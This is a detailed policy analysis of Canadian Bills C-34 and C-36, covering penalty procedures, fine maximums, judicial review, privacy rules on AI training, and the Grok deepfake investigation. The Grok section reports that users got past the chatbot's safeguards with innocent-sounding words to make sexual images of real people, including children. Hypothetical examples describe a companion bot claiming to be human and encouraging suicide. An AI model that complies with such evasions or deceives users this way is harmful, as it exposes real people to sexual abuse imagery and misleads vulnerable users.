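A penalty case starts with a notice of violation. Someone the Commission has authorised can issue one on reasonable grounds, up to three years after the Commission learns of the conduct. The notice names the company, describes what it did, cites the provision and states the penalty. The company then has three options:

- It can pay. This ends the case, and the law treats the company as having committed the violation.
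- It can offer an undertaking, a binding promise that may include conditions and a payment. If the Commission accepts, the case ends without a finding that the company broke the law.
- It can make representations, which means contesting the violation, the penalty or both.

If the company does nothing before the deadline, the law treats it as having committed the violation, and it owes the full amount in the notice.

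If the company contests the notice, the Commission decides whether it is more likely than not that the company committed the violation, a standard known as the balance of probabilities. It can then impose the penalty in the notice, a smaller one or none, but not a larger one. A company therefore risks little beyond legal costs and publicity by contesting. I expect most large companies to contest, or to threaten to so that they can negotiate an undertaking.

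A company can give an undertaking at any time, even before a notice, and the bill sets no maximum for the payment. An undertaking can get the Commission changes to the product without a long dispute, and can help the company avoid a finding that plaintiffs could quote in a lawsuit. The Commission may publish the text of the undertaking and can make the company publish a notice as well.

A company also escapes liability if it proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent the violation. Many duties only require "adequate" measures, and a company whose measures were inadequate will struggle to show that it was diligent. The defence matters more for duties with a fixed result, such as blocking flagged sexual content within 24 hours. If a platform had a well-staffed system but missed one deadline because of a technical failure, it would have a good argument. The companion app's operator would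 have a weak argument if it never tested whether the bot claimed to be human, and none if it had told the bot to say it was human.

The same Commission would authorise the person who issues the notice and decide whether the notice was justified. It could set up internal divisions and delegate work to them, and the common law's rules against bias would encourage it to keep investigators out of decisions, but the bill does not require that separation. Under Canadian competition law, by contrast, the Commissioner of Competition investigates a company and brings the case, and the Competition Tribunal decides it.

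### Violations and offences

The bill has two tiers of fines. In the upper tier, the maximum depends on whether the prosecutor proceeds by summary conviction, the simpler procedure, or by indictment, which is for more serious cases.

| | Violation | Offence, summary conviction | Offence, indictment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any breach of the act or regulations, and any defiance or deception of the Commission | Defying an order, breaking an undertaking, obstruction, false or misleading statements, and refusing certain demands | Same as for summary conviction |
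| Who decides | The Commission | A court | A court |
| Standard of proof | Balance of probabilities | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Maximum, whichever is greater | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue | $15 million or 4% | $20 million or 5% |
| Revenue needed for a $1 billion maximum | About $33.3 billion | $25 billion | $20 billion |
| Revenue below which the fixed amount applies | About $333 million | $375 million | $400 million |

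A company cannot be prosecuted simply for failing in one of its duties to users. If the companion app encouraged a user to kill himself because its operator had taken no precautions, the operator would face at most an administrative penalty under this act for that failure. It could face the higher fines only if it then defied or misled the Commission.

The Commission and a prosecutor cannot both pursue the same act, and whichever proceeding starts first rules out the other. But the original deception and the later refusal to obey an order are different acts, so the Commission could impose a penalty for the deception while a prosecutor took the refusal to court.

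### Testing "billions of dollars"

The table below applies the maximums to three large companies and one small one, in Canadian dollars. For Alphabet, Google's parent, it uses the figure for Google's revenue last year in the newsletter *Letters*, about $540 billion. Meta reported about US$201 billion for 2025, and press reports put OpenAI's revenue that year at about US$13 billion. Both are converted at $1.40 to the US dollar. The companion-app company is hypothetical.

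| Company | Annual revenue | Maximum for a violation | Maximum for an offence on indictment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About $540 billion | About $16 billion | About $27 billion |
| Meta | About $280 billion | About $8.4 billion | About $14 billion |
| OpenAI | About $18 billion | About $550 million | About $910 million |
| Small companion-app company | $5 million | $10 million | $20 million |

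Solomon's "billions" is therefore accurate as a maximum for Alphabet and Meta. Based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue, its maximum fine for a single violation or offence would be less than $1 billion. That will probably change before the Commission can fine anyone, because the maximum depends on revenue in the financial year before the penalty. OpenAI would need about US$24 billion in revenue that year for the maximum to reach $1 billion, and I expect it to have more, given how fast it is growing.

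The small company faces the highest maximum penalty relative to its size. A $10 million penalty would equal two years of its revenue, while Alphabet's maximum would equal about eleven days of Alphabet's revenue. The $10 million maximum also applies to individuals who run a service, such as the operator of a forum that cabinet has designated.

Linking the maximum to revenue still makes a big difference for the largest companies. Alphabet earns $10 million in about ten minutes. According to *Letters*, that used to be the maximum penalty for a first violation of Canadian competition law, and the maximum for a repeat violation was $15 million.

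#### Whose revenue counts

Under section 4, the revenue of a company's whole corporate group counts as its own when these maximums are calculated. Companies belong to the same group if one wholly owns the other, if they have the same sole owner, or if they consolidate their financial statements. Alphabet could not lower YouTube's maximum by moving YouTube into a subsidiary with little revenue.

If our companion app rents its model from OpenAI, only the app company's revenue counts, because doing business with a large company does not make a small one part of its group. A large investor's revenue would count only if the two companies consolidate their accounts or the investor owns the whole company.

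#### Each day is a separate violation

Section 84 treats a violation that continues for more than one day as a separate violation on each day. Read literally, this multiplies the maximum penalty by the number of days, so a 30-day violation could bring penalties of up to $300 million for the small companion-app company and about $486 billion for Alphabet, close to its revenue for the year.

The Commission could not justify such penalties under the rest of the bill. The daily rule is more useful against a company that might otherwise keep breaking the law because one penalty costs less than compliance. It could also let the Commission impose penalties above 3% of revenue for a serious violation that lasted months. The bill does not explain how the Commission should add up the days, though cabinet could make regulations about it.

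### Why actual penalties may be much lower

Section 85 says that the purpose of a penalty is to promote compliance "and not to punish". Section 89 lists what the Commission must consider when it sets the amount:

- the nature and scope of the violation, and the company's history of compliance;
- any benefit the company got from the violation;
- its ability to pay, and the likely effect on its business;
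- the purpose of the penalty, any factor that cabinet adds by regulation, and anything else that is relevant.

There is no minimum penalty and no formula. For the small companion-app company, ability to pay should keep the amount far below $10 million, unless the Commission is willing to put it out of business. Ability to pay would hardly restrain the Commission in a case against Alphabet, but the scope of the violation and the benefit from it usually would. A platform that blocks one image a day late seriously harms the victim but gains almost nothing, so a multibillion-dollar penalty would be very hard to defend.

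A large company can still expect a large penalty for a serious violation, because a small one would not change its behaviour. According to Lexpert, a Canadian legal publication, a court has accepted that very large administrative penalties may be necessary for deterrence. The Commission would have to choose an amount large enough to matter to Alphabet or Meta without appearing to punish the company. Until it has decided a few cases, the size of a typical penalty will be hard to predict.

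### Challenging the Commission in court

The bill gives companies no right to appeal a penalty or an order. To challenge one, they would have to apply for judicial review, in which a Federal Court judge examines whether the Commission acted lawfully and fairly. The Federal Courts Act normally gives a company 30 days to apply.

Judicial review is usually harder to win than an appeal on a question of law. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 decision in *Vavilov*, a judge normally upholds a regulator's decision if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have interpreted the law differently. If Parliament had provided an appeal, the judge would decide questions of law afresh. The difference could matter a great deal for Bill C-34, which does not define "adequate" measures and defines a chatbot awkwardly. If the Commission reasonably read that definition to cover a shop's help bot, the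 shop could lose even if the judge preferred a narrower reading. Judges would still decide constitutional questions for themselves.

A company that wins its review will usually get a new decision from the Commission, since judges seldom replace a regulator's decision with their own. Applying for review does not suspend an order or a penalty. To get a stay, the company has to show that there is a serious issue, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the stay, and that the balance of convenience favours it. Irreparable harm from a penalty will be hard to show if the company can get its money back later. The company may have a better case for staying an order to rebuild its product.

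A reasonable argument for leaving out an appeal is that victims of sexual images need a quick decision, and companies with large legal budgets can use appeals to delay. This argument is much stronger for orders to block an image than for a billion-dollar penalty. Parliament could keep the fast process for blocking orders and let companies appeal penalties on questions of law.

### When a penalty becomes criminal punishment

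Companies will probably also challenge large penalties under section 11 of the Charter, which gives anyone "charged with an offence" rights that include the presumption of innocence and a fair, public hearing before an independent and impartial adjudicator. The Department of Justice (2026) explains in its *Charter Statement* on Bill C-34 that section 11 applies if a proceeding is criminal in nature or leads to "true penal consequences". Prison always counts, and a fine counts if its purpose or effect is punitive, for example because it is out of proportion to what the regulator needs to achieve its aims.

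A company that won this argument could probably defeat the penalty altogether. The Commission decides on a balance of probabilities, treats silence as an admission, and rules on notices from its own staff or delegates. These practices are common in administrative law but would be very hard to defend in a criminal trial.

A competition case is the best guide to how the argument might go. The Commissioner of Competition accuses Google of abusing its dominance in online advertising and is seeking a penalty under a law whose maximum can reach 3% of annual worldwide revenue. Google argued that the penalty could be as high as $91 billion and would amount to criminal punishment. The Competition Tribunal rejected Google's challenge on 4 March 2026. The Competition Bureau's *Statement by Acting Commissioner of Competition* (2026) welcomed the ruling as confirming the Tribunal's "clear authority" to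 order such penalties.

Google's figure is more than five times 3% of one year's revenue. *Letters* describes the competition maximum as applying to annual revenues "over the course of the conduct", which would help explain why the figure is so high. The daily rule in Bill C-34 could produce similarly large theoretical totals.

McCarthy Tétrault's *Eye-Watering (but not Unconstitutional) Penalties* (2026) sets out the Tribunal's reasoning. The Tribunal used four factors from *Guindon*, a 2015 Supreme Court case about a tax penalty: the size of the penalty, who receives the money, whether regulatory aims or principles of criminal sentencing determine the amount, and whether the penalty carries a stigma. The size and the basis for the amount mattered most. The Tribunal stressed that the maximum is not the default, that the law directs it not to punish, and that $91 billion was hypothetical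 because nobody had yet imposed a penalty. It also said extremely high penalties might be needed to stop large companies from treating them as a cost of doing business.

McCarthy Tétrault, a law firm that advises companies on competition cases, finds this reasoning circular. In the Tribunal's view, a penalty would be unconstitutional only if it were too high, and the Tribunal can avoid that by choosing the right amount. I think the circularity is less of a problem than the firm suggests. A law can be valid even if some of the penalties it allows would be unconstitutional, and a company can challenge such a penalty when it receives one. The firm itself thinks the ruling arguably leaves room for such a challenge.

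Bill C-34 has much in common with the competition law. Its penalties also aim at compliance, and the Commission also has to weigh a list of factors. But there are two differences that could help a company:

- Competition law first looks to three times the benefit from the conduct, and uses 3% of worldwide revenue only if nobody can reasonably determine that benefit. Under Bill C-34, the 3% applies whether or not the company gained anything, and the benefit is only one factor in setting the amount.
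- The Competition Tribunal hears both sides in a contested case that someone else has brought. The Commission would judge its own case and might not hold a hearing.

I doubt either difference would be enough for a court to strike down the whole penalty system, given how firmly the Tribunal separated the maximum from the likely amount. A penalty of several billion dollars imposed without a hearing would be much more vulnerable, as would a $10 million penalty against an individual.

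Google has appealed the competition ruling, as The Wire Report's *Google appeals dismissal of Charter challenge in ad market monopoly case* (2026) reported later in March, and a tribunal's ruling does not bind the courts that would review the Commission. In an order from the same month, the Competition Tribunal's *Commissioner of Competition v Google Canada Corporation and Google LLC* (2026) scheduled a six-week hearing on the main case to start on 25 January 2027, more than two years after the Commissioner filed the case. The Commission's simpler process should be faster, but a company facing a billion-dollar penalty will have a strong incentive to delay it.

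### Collecting the money

An unpaid penalty is a debt to the Crown. The Commission can issue a certificate for the amount and register it in the Federal Court, where it has the same effect as a judgment. The government can then collect as it would from any debtor, for example by seizing property or intercepting money that others owe the company. Any proceeding to recover the debt must start within three years of the date it becomes payable. The money goes to the federal treasury, and victims receive none of it.

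This should work against Alphabet and Meta, which have Canadian offices and sell a great deal of advertising to Canadian businesses, but the government would have to find assets belonging to the company that owes the penalty. The corporate-group rule raises the maximum penalty but does not make every company in the group liable for it. If the operator is the American parent, the government cannot automatically take money from its Canadian subsidiary.

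Collecting from a foreign company with no assets in Canada would be much harder. The government might intercept any subscription money that a Canadian payment company still owes the foreign company. Otherwise, it would have to ask a court in the company's home country to enforce the debt, and courts in common-law countries traditionally refuse to enforce one another's penalties. Many American states have written this exception into their laws on foreign judgments. Calling the penalty "administrative" might not avoid the exception.

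Suppose the operator of the Halifax companion app is a small company abroad with no Canadian staff or bank account. If it ignored the notice, the law would treat it as having committed the violation, and it would owe up to $10 million that Canada had little prospect of collecting. The Commission could order it to fix the app, but the bill gives the Commission no power to make app stores remove the app or internet providers block it. Unless the company had a reason to cooperate, the Commission might only be able to publish its name.

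## Moving private-sector privacy enforcement to the Commission

The operator of the Halifax companion app would hold months of its users' private conversations. Bill C-34 regulates how the app treats those users, while privacy law governs what the operator can do with the conversations, such as training a new model on them or passing them to an advertiser. Bill C-36 would make the Commission responsible for enforcing that privacy law as well.

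### A commissioner inside the Commission

Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), a statement on how the bill fits with the Charter, describes who would enforce the bill's new privacy law, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Cabinet would designate one member of the renamed Commission as the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, who would investigate complaints, audit companies and issue notices of contravention. The full Commission would review those notices, publish guidance and educate the public. That commissioner and at least one other member would form a Privacy and Consumer Data Division, which would approve industry codes of practice and help settle disputes.

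The new title is easy to confuse with that of the Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, who would keep only his oversight of government. He would still handle complaints about the tax agency, for example, but the Commission would handle those about banks.

The privacy act applies to any organization that handles personal information in the course of commercial activity, from Meta to a driving school. The Logic notes that this includes foreign firms operating in Canada. The act has no user threshold, and cabinet does not have to designate the organizations it covers. It exempts journalism, art and literature, and people handling data for purely personal reasons.

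### How a privacy case would run

The father in Moncton could only make a submission about the app's deception under Bill C-34, whereas Bill C-36 would let someone with a privacy grievance make a formal complaint. They could start with the company, which would have to investigate any complaint and fix what it finds wrong, or go to the regulator. The new commissioner could also start a case without a complaint.

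The new commissioner could require companies to produce records and could enter business premises, much as the Privacy Commissioner can now. A case could end in a compliance agreement, or the new commissioner could issue a notice containing an order, a penalty or both. The company could then ask the Commission to review the notice. The Commission could decide without a hearing, or hold all or part of the hearing in private.

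| | PIPEDA today | Bill C-36 | Digital Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding orders | Only from the Federal Court | From the regulator | From the regulator |
| Maximum administrative penalty | None | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue | $10 million or 3% |
| Maximum fine for an offence | $100,000 | $25 million or 5% | $20 million or 5% |
| Challenging a penalty | Does not arise | Review by the Commission, then an appeal to the Federal Court | Judicial review only |

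Under both bills, the maximum is the greater of the two amounts. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that the 5% maximum in Bill C-36 applies only to certain offences. These include knowingly breaking specific obligations, obstructing an investigation, disobeying an order the Commission made after a review, and re-identifying people from data a company had stripped of direct identifiers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue would face the fixed maximum of $25 million.

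Companies would get more protection under the privacy act than under the Digital Safety Act. One member of the Commission would issue the notice and the Commission would review it, although the reviewers would be that member's colleagues. A company could also appeal to a court. The maximum administrative penalty is the same under both acts, so it is hard to see why a company should be able to appeal over misused data but not over a chatbot that encouraged self-harm.

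The bill would also keep PIPEDA's existing offences, including one that covers employers who punish staff for reporting a privacy breach in good faith. An engineer at the companion app should therefore be protected for reporting a leak of chat logs, although Bill C-34 does not protect an engineer who reports the bot's deception.

### Suing a company

Canadian privacy law has usually required people to wait for the regulator before suing. Under PIPEDA, a person can ask the Federal Court for damages only after the Privacy Commissioner has reported on a complaint or ended the investigation. Bill C-27, the failed predecessor of Bill C-36, would have allowed a lawsuit under the act only after a conviction or a final finding that the company had broken the law. Bill C-36 follows C-27 closely in most places and probably has the same requirement.

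Under that model, victims could not get compensation under the act while the regulator worked through a backlog, and might never get it if the regulator settled the case without a finding. They could still sue on other grounds, such as negligence or breach of contract, but would have to prove the company's fault themselves.

### Training AI on personal data

Companies that train AI models would have to follow the bill's general rules on consent, since it has no separate chapter on AI. Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026) compares the text side by side with its predecessors.

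By default, a company needs valid consent. It must explain in plain language what information it will collect, why, how it will use it, and the foreseeable consequences. It cannot refuse service to people who decline to share more than the service needs. A chatbot company that wanted to train its next model on users' conversations could ask for permission on those terms or try to rely on one of three exceptions.

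#### De-identified data

Section 21 lets a company use personal information without consent for internal research, analysis and development if it de-identifies the information first. This means changing the data so that nobody can directly identify the person from it, though some risk of identification remains. Deleting names, addresses and account numbers from chat logs might be enough if the company's precautions are proportionate to the sensitivity of the data.

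Chat logs are hard to de-identify well. Someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce may be easy to recognise without a name. It is also unclear whether training a model counts as "internal" development when the training happens in-house but the model is sold to the public.

De-identified data still counts as personal information, but a company does not have to give people access to it, correct it or delete it. A user who objects to the training would therefore need to withdraw consent and ask for deletion before the company de-identifies the chats.

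#### Legitimate interest

Section 18 lets a company use a person's data without consent for an activity in which the company has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs any foreseeable harm to that person. The use must be one that a reasonable person would expect, and its purpose must not be to influence the behaviour or decisions of the person whose data is used. The company must first carry out a privacy impact assessment and take reasonable steps to reduce the harm.

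Bill C-27 had a similar exception for collecting and using data. Bill C-36 extends it to disclosing data, a change Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) also highlights. An AI company could try to use the exception to obtain another company's customer records for training, if both companies could justify it. However, Bill C-36 requires a fuller assessment than Bill C-27 did, and the Commission can ask to see it.

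Much will depend on what the Commission thinks people expect. Users of a general assistant may know that companies train on conversations, since the practice is common and often in the news, but someone confiding in a companion app may not expect it. The ban on influencing behaviour should rule out using this exception to target advertising, but it is less clear whether it also rules out training a model to keep users talking.

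#### Public information

AI companies also collect text and images from the open web. Section 50 allows them to use publicly available personal information without consent only if regulations specify that kind of information. The list in the present regulations is short and was written when telephone directories were in common use. A post that anyone can read is therefore not automatically exempt from the consent requirement.

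Cabinet could add to the list under the new act without going back to Parliament. Adding public social media posts, for example, would do more for AI developers than anything else in the bill, and would take away much of people's control over them. An AI company could also argue that scraping the web falls under legitimate interest, but neither exception would apply if the company broke into a computer system to get the data.

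Companies would also have to assess the privacy risks before sending personal information out of Canada, which C-27 did not require. The rule would affect many small Canadian businesses, because a clinic or shop that puts customer records into an American chatbot is sending them abroad.

### Deletion

Solomon said the bill would give people "more power to require companies to delete personal information they should no longer hold", according to IAPP's *Canada's Bill C-36 introduces privacy reforms, enforcement changes*. A person could request deletion in writing if the company had obtained or used the information illegally, if the person had withdrawn consent, or if the company no longer needed the information for a service the person had requested. The company could comply by deleting or anonymizing the information.

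There are several exceptions, and the most useful to AI companies would let a company refuse a deletion request if deletion would have an "undue adverse effect" on the company that outweighs any potential harm to the person. The company would have to give its reasons in writing to both the person and the Commission. The new exception applies to minors, unlike a narrower one in C-27 for data that a company already planned to delete.

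A company can easily delete a chat log, but removing what a trained model has learned from it may require retraining, which can cost millions of dollars. The company would have a strong argument for refusing to retrain if one person's data posed little risk, but a much weaker one if the model could reproduce that person's medical history.

This exception does not cover information that a company collected, used or disclosed illegally. If the Commission found that a company had trained a model on illegally scraped data, someone whose information was in that data could ask for deletion without having to show that their interest outweighed the company's costs. The company might argue that a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, do not contain personal information. The bill does not settle that point, which will probably decide the first large case about AI training.

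### Children, automated decisions and prices

The bill treats anyone under 18 as a child and lists children's data among its examples of sensitive information. Companies would need stronger safeguards for this data, would usually have to get express consent, and would have to publish how long they keep it. A parent could exercise a child's rights, but a child capable of doing so could exercise them personally. A 16-year-old could therefore ask a companion app to delete their conversations without involving a parent.

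The rules on automated decisions cover any technology that assists or replaces human judgment, including AI and simple scoring formulas. They apply to predictions, recommendations and decisions that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on a person. If a landlord's software rejected a tenant, the tenant could ask what type of information the software used, where it came from and the main reasons for the rejection. The landlord would normally have 30 days to answer, and would have to let the tenant make a written case to an employee who could review the result.

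C-27 would have required the explanation but not the chance to respond to it. The new right would not guarantee a different decision, and the rules do not require a company to test its software for bias beforehand. The act also covers job applicants only at federally regulated employers such as banks and airlines, so an Ontario retailer could generally use AI to sort applications without having to give anyone an explanation under this act.

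The government also says the bill would limit the use of personal data to charge some customers more than others. The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* reported in June that the details were still missing. The bill's general rules offer some protection, because a company can use personal data only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even if the customer has consented. Charging someone more for a flight because their messages suggest a family emergency should fail that test, and a student discount should pass. Many other cases are less clear, such as offering a coupon only to shoppers who look likely to leave.

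### Where Quebec fits in

Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, already has the kind of power Ottawa is proposing. It can impose administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, and a court can impose fines of up to $25 million or 4% for offences.

Bill C-36 would leave that regulator and its work in place. Cabinet could exempt organizations from the federal act for data they handle within a province, as it has done for Quebec under PIPEDA. A Montréal gym that misused its members' data would then answer to Quebec alone. The federal act would still apply to data that crosses a provincial or national border, and to federally regulated businesses such as banks and telephone companies.

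A large AI company serving Quebec from California would probably have to deal with both regulators. Section 81 would let them share information, coordinate their work and agree on how to handle complaints that interest them both, but it would not require either to defer to the other. Both could therefore investigate the same conduct and each seek a penalty, although a court might consider the combined amount when judging whether the second penalty was reasonable.

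Until the federal law takes effect, Quebec will remain the main place in Canada where a business risks a large penalty for misusing personal data. Quebec's regulator is also relevant to the debate over the transfer because it oversees both government and business, and the National Assembly appoints its members by a two-thirds vote.

### The case for one regulator

In its backgrounder on the bill, the Government of Canada (2026) argues that a joint mandate would make the rules more coherent and let the Commission draw on its members' different expertise. It cites age checks, synthetic content and children's safety as issues that involve both privacy and online safety. According to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator*, officials gave reporters the similar example of children's data, which raises privacy issues but also depends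 on how platforms design their products.

Bill C-34 and the privacy act overlap, and the bill's chatbot crisis rule may be the best example. Interrupting a user who expresses suicidal thoughts means using sensitive personal information to influence someone's behaviour, which the business exceptions to consent in section 18 of the privacy act exclude. The company could get consent or look for another exception, but it would need clear advice on how to satisfy both laws. A single regulator could give that advice and would be less likely to punish a company for following it.

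But regulators can cooperate without merging. Bill C-36 would let the Commission make agreements with the competition and telecommunications regulators to coordinate their work and handle complaints of mutual interest. Parliament could give the Commission and the Privacy Commissioner the same option. In Britain, separate regulators for privacy and online safety already work together this way.

A merger would also split cases that involve both a company and a public body between two regulators. When Clearview AI scraped photographs of Canadians for its facial recognition service, the Privacy Commissioner investigated both the company and the RCMP, which had used the service. Under Bill C-36, the Commission would investigate the company, and the Privacy Commissioner would investigate the RCMP. Cases like this could become more common as governments buy more AI from private companies.

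### The case against the transfer

Most critics support stronger penalties but object to who would impose them. Geist (2026) argues in *Canada's Digital Super Regulator* that the same five cabinet appointees would have to regulate speech on the largest platforms and oversee how every organization in the country uses personal data. Privacy could easily get less of their attention, because a violent video that is spreading quickly needs a response within hours, while an investigation into a data broker can wait another month.

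*David Loukidelis on Why Stripping Privacy Enforcement from Canada’s Privacy Commissioner*, an episode of Geist's Law Bytes podcast, shows that Geist is not the only one concerned. The episode's title describes the transfer as "unnecessarily risky". Loukidelis was British Columbia's privacy commissioner from 1999 to 2010 and enforced the province's own private-sector privacy law.

#### Independence

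Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer at Gowling WLG, told Canadian Lawyer for its article *Bill C-36 mixes the old with the new in Canada's privacy overhaul* that the new regulator would be "much closer to the government". Guilmain knew of no other regulator like it anywhere. Both houses of Parliament approve the Privacy Commissioner's appointment, but cabinet alone would choose the Commission member who would take over the job.

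OpenMedia's campaign page *Fix Bill C-36* says the Commission would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment. The privacy act does not name Solomon but lets cabinet choose the responsible minister, with the minister of industry as the default. Whether cabinet chooses a minister or the default applies, that minister could face the same conflict between promoting the technology sector and policing it.

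Two provisions strengthen this concern. Section 78 would require the Commission to consult the minister when it writes guidance on how it enforces the act, including when to open cases and how to use penalties, though the minister could not veto the guidance. Section 77 would require the Commission to consider economic growth, competition and innovation, where relevant, whenever it uses its powers. The same list of factors includes the best interests of children. Still, a company defending its use of training data could point to the innovation factor, and the minister promoting the AI industry could have a say in how the Commission handles such cases.

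Age checks would create another conflict of interest. The Commission would decide whether a platform's method was good enough to keep out under-16s. If that method later leaked people's face scans, the Commission would also have to investigate. It might be reluctant to find fault with a system it had accepted, a problem an outside privacy regulator would not have.

#### Expertise and delay

Guilmain also pointed out that the Privacy Commissioner's office has spent 25 years building its expertise and reputation, and that a new body would need time to match them. The Commission could reduce the loss of expertise by hiring many of the office's investigators, but it would have to recruit people to regulate social media and chatbots at the same time.

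Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites an estimate by Geist that the new privacy law would not take effect until about 2030. Any major privacy law needs regulations and time for companies to prepare, so the transfer cannot account for all of the delay. But the transfer adds the work of building a regulator and makes privacy reform wait for the more controversial Bill C-34.

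### Giving the Privacy Commissioner the same powers

The obvious alternative is to leave enforcement with the Privacy Commissioner and let the office issue orders and penalties, which it cannot do now. The office already has investigators, procedures and relationships with regulators abroad. In 2025, Dufresne and the British privacy regulator jointly investigated a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe. The British regulator fined the company £2.31 million, but Dufresne had no power to fine it.

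In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36*, Dufresne (2026) welcomed the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, the mandatory privacy impact assessments and the stronger enforcement powers. Dufresne was neutral on the transfer, noting that the Commission would take over the work and that the commissioner's office would give Parliament its views after studying the bill. Dufresne has long asked for stronger powers but has not campaigned against the transfer, so critics can cite those requests, but not as an objection to moving the powers elsewhere.

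The government has responded to this alternative by pointing to overlap, which is a reason for the two regulators to work closely together but does not explain why the Privacy Commissioner could not have the new powers. The government's own Bill C-27 would have left private-sector privacy with the Commissioner, who could have issued orders and recommended penalties to a separate tribunal.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping some distance between the officer who investigates companies and advocates for privacy and the body that sets the penalties. The tribunal proposed in Bill C-27 would have separated these roles. Quebec separates them within one regulator, which has one division for oversight and another for deciding disputes. Parliament could adopt either model without moving privacy enforcement to a new Commission.

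## Two recent Canadian cases tested against the bills

On 11 June 2026, the day after Miller introduced Bill C-34, Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne found that X and its sister company xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by letting people make sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok. Dufresne had no power to fine them, and the companies refused to switch off the tool. In the same months, Ottawa was dealing with a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by a teenager who had used ChatGPT. This section covers what the Commission could have done in each case if both bills had already been in force, the Commission had been fully staffed, and X, Grok and ChatGPT had all had enough users to be regulated.

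### The Grok deepfakes

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added image editing to Grok in stages during 2025. On 23 and 24 December it put an "Edit Image" button on pictures on X, including pictures of strangers. Users soon found that innocent-sounding words such as "paint" or "floss" could get past Grok's safeguards and produce sexual images of real people.

Dufresne's findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), give the timeline. The companies say they began investigating on 28 December. That day Grok's account on X posted an apology for an image of two girls, aged about 12 to 16, in sexualised attire. xAI did not block the account from making such images until 8 January, or extend the block to the other versions of Grok until 14 January.

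Nobody knows how many sexualised deepfakes Grok made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated about 3 million worldwide between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 images of children. Dufresne did not endorse any figure. X told him that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images made in its own app.

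Dufresne opened his investigation on 15 January. The companies argued that users were responsible for whatever they asked Grok to make. Dufresne disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. He found that a deepfake of a real person is that person's personal information, even though what it shows is false. He also found that the companies needed express consent, which they had no process to obtain, and that a reasonable person would not consider this use of people's pictures appropriate. xAI had assessed Grok's privacy risks in advance but had rated the periodic generation of sexual deepfakes as "low" risk.

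He recommended that the companies:

- suspend Grok Imagine, the image generator, until they could show that their safeguards worked;
- set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with new products;
- give his office an independent audit of the safeguards every year;
- prove that they were regularly looking for deepfakes that got past the safeguards;
- report on their plans for clearer warnings to users and better testing before release.

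The companies refused to suspend the tool but agreed to the rest, and promised quarterly reports. They said they had improved detection of requests to remove clothing and restricted image generation for non-paying users. X also said that Grok's violations had fallen by about half, but did not give the starting number. Dufresne concluded that the complaint was well founded and still unresolved. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* quotes the criticism that the safeguards should have been in place "at the outset, not after the fact".

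Dufresne could take no further action, and in a news release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, he cited the case as a reason to add financial penalties and binding orders to the law.

### What the Commission could have done about Grok

The power to issue compliance orders would have mattered most. If the Commission had reasonable grounds to believe that xAI's measures against harmful content were inadequate, it could have ordered xAI to suspend image editing, which Dufresne could only recommend.

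The order would have had to come quickly. xAI had introduced its main restrictions by the time Dufresne opened his investigation, and he published his findings five months later. A Commission working at that pace would have missed the worst two weeks. It could have moved faster because it can issue an order before finishing a penalty case, but somebody would have had to notice the problem during the Christmas holidays and gather enough evidence to act.

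#### Which images the bill covers

Bill C-34 covers AI-made images of an identifiable person who appears nude, nearly nude or engaged in explicit sexual activity, if it is reasonable to suspect that the person does not consent. "Nearly nude" should cover many of the images that users made by asking Grok to undress someone. But the image must also be "likely to be mistaken" for a real recording. X could argue that nobody would make that mistake when the request to Grok appears directly above the image. The better reading is that the test concerns the image itself, because anyone can copy it and post it without the request. An obvious cartoon would still fall outside the definition, even if it was humiliating.

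The separate category for child sexual content does not require realism, but it mostly requires images to show explicit sexual activity or a child's sexual organs. A picture of a girl in sexualised clothing might show neither. It would then be covered only if it qualified as an intimate image, and a stylised version might fall outside both categories.

#### Removal within 24 hours

The bill would treat the three ways of using Grok differently. The last column assumes that each version counts as a chatbot service, which is less certain for the account that replies in public threads.

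| Version of Grok | Who runs it | Who sees the image | Must X remove it within 24 hours? | Who has the chatbot duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The @Grok account, which replies to posts on X | xAI | Anyone who can see the thread | Yes, once X finds it or a user flags it | xAI |
| The chatbot built into X | X Corp. | The user, and anyone with the link | Only if someone posts it publicly | X Corp. |
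| The separate Grok app and website | xAI | The user, and anyone with the link | Only if someone posts it publicly on X | xAI |

The removal rule would have helped people who found an image of themselves in a public thread. They could have flagged it, and X would have had a day to block it in Canada. If X refused, they could have complained to the Commission.

The removal duty would have done little to reduce the number of deepfakes Grok produced. News reports cited in Dufresne's findings put Grok's output at more than 6,000 sexualised deepfakes an hour worldwide. At that rate, Grok could make about 144,000 more in the 24 hours X had to remove one. The chatbot duty suits this problem better because it applies when Grok gives an image to the user who requested it, even if nobody else ever sees it.

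The Commission still probably could not have ordered the regular monitoring that Dufresne recommended, because the bill does not make companies search for harmful content. The companies agreed to the monitoring voluntarily.

#### Privacy orders and the maximum penalty

Under Bill C-36, Dufresne's findings on consent and appropriate purposes would have been grounds for a binding order and a penalty. BetaKit reports that the bill's right to deletion would also cover deepfake images and videos on commercial platforms. A victim could therefore have demanded that X delete an image without showing that it met the definition in Bill C-34.

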